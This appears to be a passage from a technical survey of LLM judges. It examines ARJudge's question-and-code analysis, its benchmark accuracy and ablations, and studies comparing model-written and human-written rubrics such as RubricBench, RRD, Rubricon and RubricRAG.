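$$e \sim \text{LLM}(f, \text{prompt}_{\text{explain}})$$

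$$r = \text{LLM}(e, q, \text{prompt}_{\text{check}})$$

A model first receives only the function $f$ and writes an explanation $e$ of what the code does. A model then compares $e$ with the question $q$, and the result $r$ indicates whether they match. If they don't, the function is discarded. Because the model that explains the code never sees the question, it is less likely to read the intended purpose into code that does something else.

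Reverse validation is good at finding code that checks the wrong thing, but much weaker at finding bugs in code that checks the right thing. Suppose the question is whether an answer has at least 300 words. If the function counts characters, the explanation will mention characters and reveal the mismatch. But if the function counts words by splitting the text only at spaces, it will count two words separated only by a line break as one. The explanation will probably still describe a word count with a minimum of 300, which matches the question, so the faulty function stays in the training data.

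The usual way to find bugs is to run the code on inputs with known correct results. *Self-play with Execution Feedback* (Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2024) includes this step in AutoIF, an earlier method for producing training data. A model writes several checking functions for each instruction and several test cases with expected results. AutoIF keeps a function only if it gives the expected result on more than half of the test cases, and keeps a test case only if more than half of the functions give its expected result. It then translates each remaining function back into an instruction and drops the pair if the new instruction contradicts the original, which is close to reverse validation.

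The AutoIF paper also measured how much each filter helped, by training Qwen2-7B to follow instructions on data made with and without it. Removing back-translation lowered the share of IFEval prompts on which the model met every constraint (on the loose check) by 0.8 points, and removing the test cases lowered it by 1.6. On FollowBench, which has more open-ended instructions, the losses were 0.7 and 1.5 points. These differences are small, and they measure the trained model's performance, not the number of faulty functions. Still, they suggest that the test cases, which ARJudge's filtering lacks, are the more useful of the two steps. But the test cases can still miss errors, because the same model writes both the tests and the functions and can misread an instruction the same way twice.

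Xu and colleagues don't report how many functions each filter removed, or how many of the remaining 6,000 were wrong. Other researchers could find out, because the first author has published the training data and the trained model in the *ARJudge* repository, under the username kaishxu.

### From two answers to a verdict

When ARJudge compares two answers, the Analyzer first reads the instruction and writes three to six questions. It then compares the answers on each question in turn, choosing between words and code without any outside signal. In the training data, analyses in words begin with one stock phrase and analyses in code with another ("Let's write a Python function"), and the Analyzer has learned which opening suits which kind of question. If it writes a function, a Python interpreter runs the function on both answers, and the printed output serves as the analysis.

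The Refiner receives the instruction, both answers and all the analyses. It is prompted to assess the analyses, revise them in light of what the instruction requires, and name a winner. One comparison therefore takes five to eight passes through a 7-billion-parameter model, compared with one pass for an ordinary prompted judge.

In an example from Xu and colleagues, a user is applying to be "secretary of state" for a national parks association in the UK. The user pastes in the job description and asks for a first draft of a cover letter that refers to each bullet point, saying they will discuss their experience and edit paragraphs later. The first answer is a letter with an introduction describing it as a draft that covers each of the key functions in the job description. The second is a shorter letter that mentions a background in environmental policy.

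The Analyzer wrote three questions:

- On whether the answer is a clear, structured and relevant first draft for this job, the analysis favoured the first answer and noted that the second was much shorter and less detailed.
- On whether the answer has a professional tone and fits the user's plan to discuss and edit, the analysis again favoured the first answer. It marked the second down for not inviting further discussion or edits.
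- On whether the answer refers to each bullet point, the Analyzer wrote a function. The output was 50% for the first answer and 0% for the second.

The Refiner reviewed all this and chose the first answer.

That is probably the right verdict, but there are problems with how the judge reached it. The user's remark about discussing their experience describes what the user will do next, but the Analyzer treated it as a requirement for the letter. The code's result is also doubtful, because a letter can refer to a duty in the job description without repeating its wording, and a short function can hardly do more than look for matching words. Xu and colleagues print the output but not the function, so a reader can't tell whether the first letter skipped half the bullet points or rephrased them. This does little harm in a comparison as long as the better letter gets the higher figure, but it would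 matter more if someone used the 50% as a score.

### Accuracy on five test sets

Xu and colleagues tested ARJudge on pairs from JudgeLM, PandaLM, Auto-J and MT-Bench, and on the four adversarial groups of LLMBar. They left out every pair that the labels call a tie. For Auto-J's test that means 373 of 1,392 pairs, which is why Auto-J scores so much higher here than in the 2024 comparison by Huang and colleagues. These are average accuracies in percent:

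| Judge | JudgeLM | PandaLM | Auto-J | MT-Bench | LLMBar | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted | 82.9 | 86.4 | 78.2 | 80.8 | 83.4 | 82.3 |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 81.8 | 83.1 | 78.6 | 78.8 | 79.8 | 80.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3, prompted | 83.2 | 87.4 | 82.9 | 79.7 | 68.6 | 80.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, prompted | 80.0 | 80.7 | 73.8 | 75.2 | 52.6 | 72.5 |
| ARJudge | 81.0 | 82.4 | 78.5 | 78.3 | 68.2 | 77.7 |
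| Prometheus 2 (7B) | 76.5 | 76.3 | 75.1 | 74.3 | 41.5 | 68.7 |
| Auto-J (13B) | 77.9 | 77.2 | 79.7 | 75.0 | 27.8 | 67.5 |
| JudgeLM (7B) | 81.8 | 70.3 | 66.1 | 64.6 | 28.1 | 62.2 |
| PandaLM (7B) | 69.9 | 73.1 | 65.2 | 74.0 | 25.9 | 61.6 |

ARJudge has the best mean of the fine-tuned judges by nine points. But Qwen2.5-7B, the model it started from, already beat the other fine-tuned judges without any judge training. Auto-J started from Llama-2-13B-chat, a 2023 model, so part of ARJudge's lead over it comes from a better base. It is fairer to compare ARJudge with Qwen2.5-7B, which it beats by 5.2 points on the mean.

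LLMBar accounts for about 60% of that gain. On the other four sets, ARJudge improved on its base model by 1.0, 1.7, 4.7 and 3.1 points. The 4.7-point gain was on Auto-J's test, which most resembles the training data because Li and colleagues drew the training and test pairs from the same pool. MT-Bench is a cleaner test because they kept it out of their pairwise training data, and ARJudge still gained 3.1 points on it.

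The LLMBar result is more interesting, since Xu and colleagues trained on nothing like its deliberately misleading answers. The gain was very uneven across the four groups:

| Judge | Neighbor | GPTInst | GPTOut | Manual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, prompted | 47.0 | 56.0 | 61.7 | 45.6 |
| ARJudge | 72.4 | 73.4 | 60.7 | 67.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3, prompted | 61.6 | 76.6 | 69.2 | 67.4 |

In Neighbor and GPTInst, the wrong answer is a good answer to a slightly different instruction. One instruction in Neighbor is to calculate the surface area of a cube with side length 4. The right answer is "96", and the wrong one explains the general formula at some length. A judge can easily pick the right answer if it first writes the question "Does the answer give the surface area of this particular cube?"

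In GPTOut, Zeng and colleagues had GPT-4 write an answer to the original instruction that looks right but is unhelpful or incorrect. For instance, when the instruction is to make up a nickname, the wrong answer offers "Nickname". Questions drawn from the instruction help less here, because the answer appears to satisfy them. ARJudge scored a point below its base model on this group. The figure is rough because GPTOut has only 47 pairs, but it fits the idea that self-written questions mainly help a judge notice when an answer is off topic.

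### Steady verdicts that are wrong

PandaLM had a position agreement of 82.5% on LLMBar, higher than ARJudge's 72.9% and close to GPT-4o's 83.4%. Its average accuracy was 25.9%. If we assume that each judge always named a winner, we can work out from the two measures how often it was right in both orders, wrong in both, or changed its pick when the answers swapped places:

| Judge | Right in both orders | Wrong in both orders | Pick changed |
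|---|---|---|---|
| PandaLM | 17% | 65% | 18% |
| Prometheus 2 | 30% | 47% | 22% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, prompted | 35% | 30% | 34% |
| ARJudge | 55% | 18% | 27% |
| DeepSeek-V3, prompted | 59% | 22% | 18% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted | 79% | 12% | 10% |

PandaLM's verdicts were consistent because it reliably chose the polished answer, regardless of its position. A developer without trusted labels would have seen only the agreement figure, which would have looked reassuring.

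The same calculation shows a larger gain for ARJudge than average accuracy does. On Auto-J's test, ARJudge's average accuracy was 4.7 points above its base model's, but its position agreement was 80.3%, compared with 65.1% for the base model. It therefore got about 69% of pairs right in both orders, compared with about 56% for the base model. Auto-J got about 73% right in both orders. Li and colleagues had trained Auto-J on every pair in both orders, and Xu and colleagues describe no such step for ARJudge. On LLMBar, ARJudge still changed its pick on more than a quarter of the pairs when the order was swapped.

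### Which parts of ARJudge matter

Xu and colleagues tested ARJudge with parts removed or replaced. "Untuned, with questions" replaces the fine-tuned Analyzer with the base model, which is prompted to write questions and analyses before the Refiner gives the verdict. In "Untuned, no questions", the base model reasons freely about the two answers, and the Refiner again gives the verdict. "No refinement" keeps the fine-tuned Analyzer, but the Refiner names a winner without first reviewing the analyses in writing.

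| Variant | JudgeLM | PandaLM | Auto-J | MT-Bench | LLMBar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B alone | 80.0 | 80.7 | 73.8 | 75.2 | 52.6 |
| Untuned, no questions | 74.7 | 72.2 | 65.6 | 67.8 | 63.7 |
| Untuned, with questions | 73.1 | 75.6 | 68.7 | 70.0 | 62.5 |
| No refinement | 81.7 | 82.8 | 79.6 | 79.1 | 63.7 |
| ARJudge | 81.0 | 82.4 | 78.5 | 78.3 | 68.2 |

In Xu and colleagues' table, removing the refinement raised accuracy on four of the five test sets, by 0.4 to 1.1 points, and lowered it only on LLMBar, by 4.5 points. This contradicts their statement that accuracy drops on all test sets with these variants. The mean over the five sets fell from 77.7% to 77.4%, so the Refiner's written review adds almost nothing on average.

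The counts of changed verdicts show the same pattern. On JudgeLM's pairs, refinement changed 3.9% of the verdicts from wrong to right and 4.6% from right to wrong. On LLMBar, the figures were 7.8% and 3.6%. A developer who mostly compares ordinary answers could skip refinement and save some computing time without losing accuracy. Refinement is useful when answers may be well written but off the point.

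On LLMBar, the base model with a second pass reached 63.7% with no fine-tuning and no questions, which accounts for 11.1 points of ARJudge's 15.6-point gain. Fine-tuning without the written review also reached 63.7%. Either change alone therefore recovers most of the gain, and combining them adds another 4.5 points, so the full 15.6 points can't be attributed to the training corpus.

On the other four sets, the untuned variants scored 5 to 9 points lower than the base model alone. Fine-tuning the Analyzer raised accuracy by 7 to 10 points over the untuned variant with questions, but much of that gain only recovers the accuracy lost by adding the extra steps. Xu and colleagues suggest a link to other researchers' finding that language models can't reliably correct their own reasoning.

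Another explanation is the wording of the Refiner's prompt, which repeats almost word for word some rules that Zeng and colleagues wrote when they built LLMBar. One rule is that an answer should contain neither more nor less than the instruction asks for, which is the standard LLMBar rewards. The people who labelled the ordinary sets may often have liked answers with useful extras. If so, a judge that follows the rule would gain on LLMBar and lose elsewhere, as both untuned variants did.

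Zeng and colleagues had already tested the effect of the rules alone. With GPT-4 as the judge, adding them to the prompt raised accuracy on the adversarial groups from 73.1% to 80.8%. Having GPT-4 write its own questions as well raised it only to 82.0%. The rules did not help ChatGPT (32.0% without them, 30.6% with them), so they may not help a small model like Qwen2.5-7B. Xu and colleagues print the prompts for the Analyzer and the Refiner but not the one for the base model, and it is unclear whether the base model had the rules when it scored 52.6%. Running the base model with the rules in its prompt and no second pass would show how much of the gain comes from the rules.

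The evidence that self-written questions help is limited. The only direct comparison is between the two untuned variants, where the questions improved results by 2 to 3 points on the pairs from PandaLM, Auto-J and MT-Bench but worsened them by 1 to 2 points on the other two sets. Xu and colleagues didn't train an Analyzer without questions, or one with a fixed list of general criteria. Fine-tuning may teach a model to write better questions than it would from a prompt alone, but these experiments don't separate that from the benefit of learning to write better analyses.

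### How good is the code?

The five test sets are a weak test of the code, because instructions that a program can check are rare in this kind of data. Xu and colleagues had to add constraints to the training instructions for the same reason. They tested the code separately on IFEval, measuring how often each judge agreed with the benchmark's official program about whether an answer met its constraints, on both the strict and the loose check.

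ARJudge did about as well as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and much better than Qwen2.5-7B. None of those three models ran code. Xu and colleagues report an advantage of up to 11.1% over judging by text alone. This is a good result for a model with 7 billion parameters, and a plausible one, since a few lines of Python can count better than a model reading text.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the code, however, because ARJudge had trained on 25,000 samples, many of them about this kind of requirement, while the other models were untuned. Xu and colleagues don't report a comparison between ARJudge and the same fine-tuned Analyzer writing its analyses only in words, which would show what the code adds.

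The ARJudge paper reports that every function ARJudge wrote on IFEval ran successfully, but running without an error doesn't show that a function is correct. A function that counts characters when the question is about words also runs, and so does one that always prints "yes". The evidence that the functions tend to be right is their agreement with IFEval's official program, though that program also makes some mistakes. A later section looks at errors in checking code more closely.

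ARJudge was also trained to write code for the same kinds of constraint that IFEval uses, though on other instructions. The prompt that generated its training constraints lists IFEval's constraint types and copies their wording, including the rule that no other words should follow the required closing phrase.

Testing ARJudge on unfamiliar types of constraint would not be hard. Zhou and colleagues note that their list is easy to extend, for example by requiring output in XML (another standard data format) or a mixture of two languages. IFBench, a newer and harder benchmark, has 58 types of constraint to IFEval's 25, according to *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* (2026), and comes with a checking program for each. If ARJudge agreed with those programs nearly as often as with IFEval's, that would show it had learned to turn a requirement into code,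 not just to reproduce the 25 kinds of function it had seen.

### More questions, and what ARJudge can't do

To test whether more questions would help further, Xu and colleagues had the Analyzer write its questions several times, with a little randomness in the wording, and passed all the resulting analyses to the Refiner. On the four ordinary sets, accuracy rose with the number of rounds and was highest at four or five. On LLMBar, extra rounds made little difference or lowered accuracy. Xu and colleagues suspect that the Analyzer is less certain about these pairs and that more analyses amplify the uncertainty. Another possibility is that, with so little randomness, the Analyzer mostly repeats the same questions, so an early misjudgment appears in several analyses and influences the Refiner more.

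Five rounds of three to six questions produce 15 to 30 analyses for a single pair. The same compute could be used to take the majority of many verdicts from the base model, or to get one verdict from a larger model. Xu and colleagues don't compare ARJudge with either option at equal compute. In their main results, one pass of prompted GPT-4o was about 2.7 points more accurate on average than the standard version of ARJudge.

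The ARJudge paper acknowledges several limits. Code is ARJudge's only tool, so it can't look anything up, and an answer with an invented fact can pass every question. The paper proposes adding a search engine. The Refiner relies on the base model's reasoning, so its review may not help much when the base model is weaker. ARJudge also only compares pairs. Changing the Refiner's prompt would make it score a single answer, but nobody has trained it for that or calibrated its scores against human ones.

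## How well models write criteria for a new instruction

The experiments with ARJudge left it unclear how much a judge gains from writing its own questions. Researchers ran a cleaner test on deliberately difficult pairs of answers, keeping each judge fixed and changing only the source of the rubric. Most judges were about 55–60% accurate with their own rubrics and over 80% accurate with rubrics from human experts.

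### Four ways to produce a rubric

The simplest way to get criteria is to give a model the instruction and ask for a list. If the model writes the list before it sees any answers, it can't tailor the criteria to favour one of them, but it has to predict what mistakes the answers will contain. *RubricArmor* (2026) illustrates two failures: the model leaves out an essential criterion, so a factual error goes unchecked, or it words a criterion so loosely that a wrong answer passes.

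A developer can also show the model a better and a worse answer and ask how they differ. The resulting criteria tend to be more specific, but they cover only the faults in those answers. Another option is to retrieve rubrics that experts wrote for similar instructions and use them as examples, which requires a library of such rubrics in the right field.

The fourth way is to train a model to write rubrics. *GenRubric* (2026), for instance, started by fine-tuning a model on data that included 27,000 synthetic rubrics for code, finance, law and research tasks.

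Some judges learn to write their own criteria as part of judging. EvalPlanner writes a plan from the instruction alone and then applies it to the answers. DeepSeek-GRM reads the answers before it writes its principles, and it can repeat the whole process and add up the scores. RM-R1 writes a rubric for conversational instructions, but for reasoning problems it compares the answers with its own solution. All three learn mainly from whether the final verdict is correct, not from the quality of the plan, principles or rubric.

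### The same judge with three kinds of rubric

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *RubricBench*, collected 1,147 pairs of answers from existing sets of preference data, including HelpSteer3, PPE and RewardBench 2. They kept pairs that were hard in at least one of three ways:

- The instruction has several requirements, some of them unstated. A user who wants blockchain explained to grandparents needs an answer without jargon.
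- The worse answer looks better. It is at least one and a half times as long, has neater formatting, or sounds more confident.
- The final result doesn't reveal which answer is better, because the mistakes are in the reasoning. To find these pairs, Zhang and colleagues had several judge models write analyses and looked for at least two distinct reasoning errors.

Two annotators independently wrote a rubric for each instruction without seeing the answers. A senior reviewer then merged the two versions and kept only the criteria they agreed on. Most of the rubrics have four to six yes-or-no criteria.

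Zhang and colleagues ran each judge with no rubric, with a rubric it had written from the instruction, and with the human rubric. Random guessing would score 50%.

| Judge | No rubric | Own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 52.0% | 56.4% | 84.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.4% | 58.0% | 85.3% |
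| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9% | 59.3% | 84.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |

DeepSeek gained 19 points from its own rubric, but the other six judges gained between 1.6 and 6.5 points. Replacing a judge's own rubric with the human one added another 22 to 28 points. RM-R1 scored 44.6%, even though it was trained to write rubrics.

More computation didn't close the gap. GPT-4o-mini scored 48.0% with 4 sampled rubrics and 46.8% with 32, while Gemini 3 Flash stayed at about 57%. Having the models revise their rubrics changed accuracy by at most one percentage point. With only two randomly chosen human criteria, however, Gemini 3 Flash reached 75.4%, and with eight it reached 85.3%.

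People also did badly with model-written rubrics. Two annotators judged 100 of the pairs and were right 92% of the time with the human rubrics, but only 61% of the time with rubrics from Gemini. On the same pairs, Gemini scored 83% with the human rubrics and 54% with its own. The study didn't test people without a rubric, so it can't show whether Gemini's rubrics misled them or just failed to help.

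### Comparing the criteria themselves

Zhang and colleagues also measured how closely the generated rubrics matched the human ones. Suppose the human rubric has $M$ criteria, of which $H$ match at least one generated criterion, and the model wrote $K$ criteria, of which $U$ match no human criterion. Then

$$\text{rubric recall} = \frac{H}{M} \qquad\qquad \text{hallucination rate} = \frac{U}{K}$$

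Five published ways of prompting for a rubric recovered between 26% and 54% of the human criteria (recall), with hallucination rates from 54% to 76%. CheckEval, which starts from general criteria that people chose, had the highest recall and produced almost 15 criteria per instruction. RocketEval had the lowest hallucination rate and averaged only 4.4 criteria per instruction, but its recall was 35%.

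"Hallucination" is a misleading name for this measure, because a criterion that matches nothing in the human rubric may still be sensible. A generated criterion matches a human one only if it would accept and reject essentially the same answers, so even a slightly broader version of a human criterion counts as a hallucination. A language model did the matching, and it agreed with human annotators on 79% of a sample of 200.

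Another measurement in the study suggests that most unmatched criteria are at least somewhat relevant. Claude Haiku 4.5 rated how necessary each criterion was to its instruction, from 1 (irrelevant or invented) to 5. It gave a 1 to 10.1% of the human-written criteria and 17.9% of the model-written ones, still far below the hallucination rates.

It would also help to know what share of one person's criteria appear in another person's rubric. Zhang and colleagues could have measured this, since their two annotators wrote rubrics separately, but they don't report it. If two experts share only 60% of their criteria, a model's 54% is close to what a second expert would achieve.

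In *Exploring the Reliability of Large Language Models as Customized Evaluators* (Li, Cui and colleagues, 2023), three researchers reviewed GPT-3.5's criteria for 252 instructions. They deleted 79% of the criteria as unnecessary or invalid and hardly ever found one missing. RubricBench, in which experts wrote their own criteria, found many missing. The studies used different models and tasks, but they also used different procedures, and reviewers who are given a long list may not think of what it leaves out.

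Newer models still write different rubrics from experts. *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer* (2026) compares rubrics from three recent models, including Claude Opus 5, with physicians' rubrics from HealthBench, a set of health questions. It finds that the rubrics overlap moderately and produce moderately correlated scores, but the exact values depend on how the comparison is set up.

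### How a bad rubric reverses a verdict

In one RubricBench example, a user asks for generic Java code that converts SQL queries to the format of another database, MongoDB, and wants it to "handle all the cases". No reasonable program could do that. The human-written rubric therefore requires the answer to state this limitation, specify which queries its code supports, and include that code.

The model-written rubric is based on a face-value reading of the request. It requires complete code that uses particular software libraries and a particular design pattern, neither of which the user mentioned.

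One of the two answers gives a partial converter but claims it handles everything. The other explains that full coverage isn't feasible and offers code for a subset. The human rubric scores the second answer higher, but the model-written rubric scores the first higher because the second fails its completeness criterion. The judge could therefore apply all its own criteria correctly and still choose the wrong answer.

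The same reversal happens with harmful requests. One user asks for a detailed description of a real singer's headless body. The human rubric requires a refusal, but the model-written rubric requires vivid details of the neck, so a refusal loses points.

The wording of the prompt probably explains part of this. Zhang and colleagues generated rubrics with a prompt that told the model to write a checklist of whether an answer "strictly and accurately follows all directives". A model that follows this instruction will turn the harmful parts of a request into requirements. Gemini 3 Flash scored 25.3% on the safety pairs with that prompt and 50.0% with a different rubric-writing prompt in a later study, still far below the 91.3% it reached with human rubrics.

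### Errors that remain with human rubrics

Even with the human rubrics, the best judge was wrong on about 15% of the pairs. Zhang and colleagues describe four kinds of error:

- *Treating a requirement as optional.* A rubric required a complete replacement for a piece of code. The judge noted that one answer failed this, then chose it anyway for its better explanation.
- *Changing the weights.* A rubric required a screenplay about a real NFL quarterback. Neither answer met the NFL requirement, so the judge counted the criteria and picked the answer that met four out of five.
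- *Inventing a tie-breaker.* Two answers about drinking water met every criterion, and the judge chose between them on a point that wasn't in the rubric.
- *Failing to reject.* For the SQL instruction, a judge preferred a program because it would compile, although the program had only comments where the conversion code should have been.

The second and third cases are partly due to the rubric. A plain list of yes-or-no criteria doesn't indicate which failures are decisive or how to handle a tie. Some of the remaining errors may come from wrong labels or incomplete rubrics. On the 100 pairs that people also judged using the same rubrics, people made 8 errors and Gemini made 17, so Gemini's own mistakes may explain only about half of its errors.

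### How much of the gap comes from the test?

Zhang and colleagues conclude that judges are limited mainly by the quality of their criteria, and much less by their reasoning. The human-rubric results are good evidence for this conclusion on these pairs. But many of the pairs are in the test because the worse answer looks better, which lowers the score of any judge that reacts to appearances and leaves more room for a good rubric to help. The gain of 22 to 28 points is therefore a poor estimate of what human rubrics would add on ordinary answers.

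The no-rubric scores also vary between studies. In *Support Vector Rubrics*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-4o-mini on the same pairs with a nearly identical prompt and got 56.1% rather than 40.2%. Its score fell to 51.8% when it wrote its own rubric, whereas Zhang and colleagues had found an improvement. Across five judges, Sun and colleagues measured an average of 57.4% with no rubric and 57.3% with the judges' own rubrics. The benefit of human rubrics was much more consistent between studies. GPT-OSS-120B scored 83.1% with them, close to the 84.7% in the original study.

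On more ordinary pairs, a judge can score lower with its own rubric than with none. Sun and colleagues tested GPT-OSS-120B on RewardBench, RewardBench 2 and RM-Bench, another test set for reward models. The model averaged 87.0% across the test sets' categories with no rubric and 78.5% with its own.

Human rubrics may also give the judge part of the answer. An expert who can solve a science or programming problem can write criteria that reveal what a correct solution contains. That information would raise the judge's accuracy even if it could already identify what to check without the rubric.

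The rubrics and the preference labels may also share assumptions. One RubricBench instruction reads, in full, "120000 for 30 year what will be the savings". The human rubric requires the answer to ask for the missing interest rate rather than guess one, and the preferred answer does that. The rejected answer assumes 3% and calculates the result. Many users would be happy with a calculation that states its assumption. The rubric predicts the label here, but both may reflect the same opinion about how an assistant should behave. Hiding the answers from the annotators doesn't remove this problem.

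### Writing criteria from sample answers

A rubric can make a judge less accurate than having none, Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) found in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*. They used 350 pairs of answers from JudgeBench, all written by GPT-4o. GPT-4o picked the right answer 55.6% of the time with no rubric and 42.9% with a rubric it had written from the instruction alone. Llama-3.1-405B's accuracy fell from 57.4% to 41.5%.

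Scores below 50% could mean that the rubrics favoured wrong answers, but ties could also produce them. In this method, an answer wins only if it meets more of the criteria by weight, and two answers from the same model will often meet the same generic criteria. If ties count as errors, a rubric that can't separate the answers scores worse than random guessing.

When GPT-4o was given sample answers before writing its rubric, accuracy rose to 66.8%. Llama reached only 56.0%, still slightly below its score with no rubric.

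Shen and colleagues then developed a procedure called RRD. A model writes criteria after seeing eight sample answers. If more than two of the eight meet a criterion, the model splits it into narrower ones. The procedure drops criteria that repeat earlier ones or favour a weak model's answers over a strong model's. The average rubric grows from about 7 criteria to about 20. With RRD, GPT-4o reached 73.3% and Llama 64.8%.

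The weights are meant to stop similar criteria from counting several times. Let $\mu$ list how strongly each criterion tends to favour the better answer, $\Sigma$ describe how the criteria's errors vary together, and $w$ hold the weights. If the errors vary in the same way whichever answer is better, Shen and colleagues' bound on the chance of a wrong verdict is

$$P(\text{wrong}) \le \exp\left(-\frac{(w^\top \mu)^2}{2\, w^\top \Sigma\, w}\right)$$

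If ten criteria are equally informative, equally noisy and equally weighted, and their errors correlate at 0.5, then in this bound they are equivalent to only $10 / (1 + 9 \times 0.5) \approx 1.8$ independent criteria. Adding more of the same kind could never bring the total above 2. This is one plausible reason sampling more rubrics helped so little on RubricBench.

Much of RRD's gain depended on which models wrote the sample answers. Accuracy was 73.3% with samples from both GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but 62.3% with samples from GPT-4o alone. JudgeBench questions have correct answers, so a rubric based on a stronger model's samples can include the solution.

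RRD also failed to repeat its earlier success when tested on RubricBench. Sun and colleagues rebuilt it from the paper's description, and their version scored 57.6%, slightly below the 59.0% that the same judge scored with its own simple rubrics. It also took a lot of computation, with about 238 checks of sample answers for each test pair.

*Rubricon* starts from a similar idea. Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026), in *Rubricon*, have a model draft five rubrics and then test each criterion $c$ on sample answers from a stronger and a weaker model:

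$$e(c) = \text{pass rate of the stronger model} - \text{pass rate of the weaker model}$$

They keep the draft with the highest average $e(c)$ and add useful criteria from the other four. To find what is missing, they check the rubric against each part of the instruction. They also have a model write bad answers whose faults the rubric might miss, and one answer meant to meet every criterion. A reviewer model that can't see the rubric looks for faults in these answers, and the faults become new criteria. Finally, they remove criteria with an $e(c)$ below −0.10 and those that an evasive or weak answer could meet.

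On four benchmarks with expert rubrics, Tkachenko and colleagues ranked answers from eight models twice, once by the generated rubric and once by the expert one. The average correlation between the two rankings was 0.359 for a single draft, 0.408 after one round of additions and removals, and 0.428 after two, compared with 0.393 for RRD. The revisions improved agreement modestly, but the rankings still differed a good deal from those based on the expert rubrics.

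On RubricBench, Rubricon matched the human preference only 59.8% of the time, even though Tkachenko and colleagues left out pairs with nearly equal scores. RRD got 58.7% by the same measure. Both methods assume that a stronger model's answers are better, which is usually a safe assumption. But stronger models also write longer and more polished answers, so the criteria these methods keep may reward the same qualities that RubricBench uses to mislead judges.

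### Borrowing criteria from similar questions

In *RubricRAG*, Dhole and Agichtein (2026) tested retrieval on HealthBench, where physicians wrote the rubrics. For each new question, the method finds 20 similar ones and gives their rubrics to Qwen3-14B, which writes a new rubric. The table compares this with other ways of using the same model on 300 questions. The first column is a language model's score for how similar the generated criteria are to the physicians'. The second is the correlation between the scores that answers receive under the two rubrics.

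| Method | Similarity to physicians' criteria | Correlation of answer scores |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction only | 0.521 | 0.426 |
| Random example rubrics | 0.548 | 0.466 |
| Fine-tuning on physicians' rubrics | 0.481 | 0.457 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.551 | 0.331 |
| Retrieved rubrics, with reasoning | 0.558 | 0.495 |
| Retrieved rubrics, without reasoning | 0.567 | 0.545 |

Retrieval did best on both measures. Fine-tuning made the model's wording more like the physicians' but its meaning less so, which suggests that it learned their style better than their priorities. The advantage of retrieval over random examples is smaller than it looks in the last row, because the random-example version reasoned before writing and the retrieval version did not. With reasoning in both cases, retrieval raised the correlation from 0.466 to 0.495, and turning the reasoning off then raised it by a larger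 amount.

The retrieved rubrics helped the model write more specific criteria. One question comes from a woman in labour at a rural health post with no surgery unit. Given only the question, the model wrote mostly general criteria about urgency and safety. With the retrieved rubrics, it added practical ones, such as preparing for transport and coordinating with local emergency services. But the criteria also overlapped more. One rewards advice to transfer to a better-equipped facility and another deducts points for failing to stress it, so an answer that omits this advice loses points twice.

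### Learning a bank of criteria from human preferences

Sun and colleagues came closest to the human rubrics. Their method selects six criteria for each new instruction from a bank of about 1,000, rather than writing a new rubric. It learns the bank from about 36,000 human-labelled pairs in HelpSteer3.

To build the bank, GPT-OSS-120B looks at a preferred and a rejected answer and proposes criteria that separate them. The judge then checks each criterion $i$ on both answers. The result $\Delta_i$ is 1 if only answer $a$ passes, −1 if only $b$ passes and 0 otherwise, plus or minus 0.25 for whichever answer is better on that criterion. The overall verdict on instruction $x$ is the sign of

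$$F(x, a, b) = \sum_i \alpha_i(x)\, w_i\, \Delta_i(x, a, b)$$

where $w_i$ is the general importance of the criterion and $\alpha_i(x)$ is its relevance to this instruction. A small neural network estimates the relevance from the words in the instruction. Training lowers $\log(1 + e^{-F})$ on pairs where $a$ is the preferred answer.

After each round, the method finds pairs it still gets wrong or barely gets right. For the instructions in these pairs, GPT-OSS-120B writes plausible but inferior answers and proposes more criteria. The method then removes weak or repetitive criteria. Its name comes from support vector machines, classifiers that also depend mainly on the cases nearest the boundary.

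GPT-OSS-120B scored 82.8% on RubricBench with this bank, 59.0% with its own rubrics, and 83.1% with the human ones. Four other judges used the same bank without retraining and scored between 77.4% and 82.4%.

This shows that a model can score nearly as well without a human rubric for each instruction as with one. It is less clear that the method has learned to find the right criteria, because HelpSteer3 is one of the sources of RubricBench. Sun and colleagues removed training examples that shared a run of 13 words with the test, but the bank could still reflect the habits of the people who labelled both the training and test data.

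The details are also puzzling. Accuracy was still 81.5% with only one criterion per instruction. Science and programming make up almost half of RubricBench, but criteria specific to those fields account for only 34 of the 45,693 selections that Sun and colleagues report. (Six criteria for each of 1,147 pairs would give only 6,882 selections, so the count must include something else.) Yet general criteria raised accuracy on science questions from 60.8% with no rubric to 82.4%. Some of these criteria cover the accuracy of the response, but a judge with no rubric presumably tries to assess that too.

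The criteria in the bank may reflect some consistent difference between the answers in each pair. Length is an obvious candidate, since many rejected answers are much longer and some criteria penalise unrequested material. Neither Sun and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues report how often picking the shorter answer would be right, though this would be easy to check.

Choosing and weighting the criteria mattered more than how the model came up with them. Accuracy fell to 64.3% when Sun and colleagues gave the selected criteria equal weight, but only to 73.5% when they asked the model what makes a good answer instead of what separates two answers. *The Coverage Selection Gap* (2026) similarly argues that models are limited more by their ability to rank criteria than by their ability to think of them.

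The gain was much smaller on the three reward-model benchmarks, where the bank raised GPT-OSS-120B's average from 87.0% to 87.2%. But on RewardBench 2, precise instruction following rose from 67.5% to 81.9%, while safety fell from 83.3% to 72.4%. Only 33 of the criteria in the bank concern safety, because HelpSteer3 has few examples of refusals.

Even on RubricBench, the bank and the human rubrics led to different verdicts on 27% of the pairs, and when they disagreed, each was right about half the time. In one case, a user asked for a polished version of a self-introduction for graduate school. The bank's criteria favoured a neat list of suggestions over the rewritten text, because none of them measured whether the answer did what the user wanted.

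## How reliably judges apply criteria they are given

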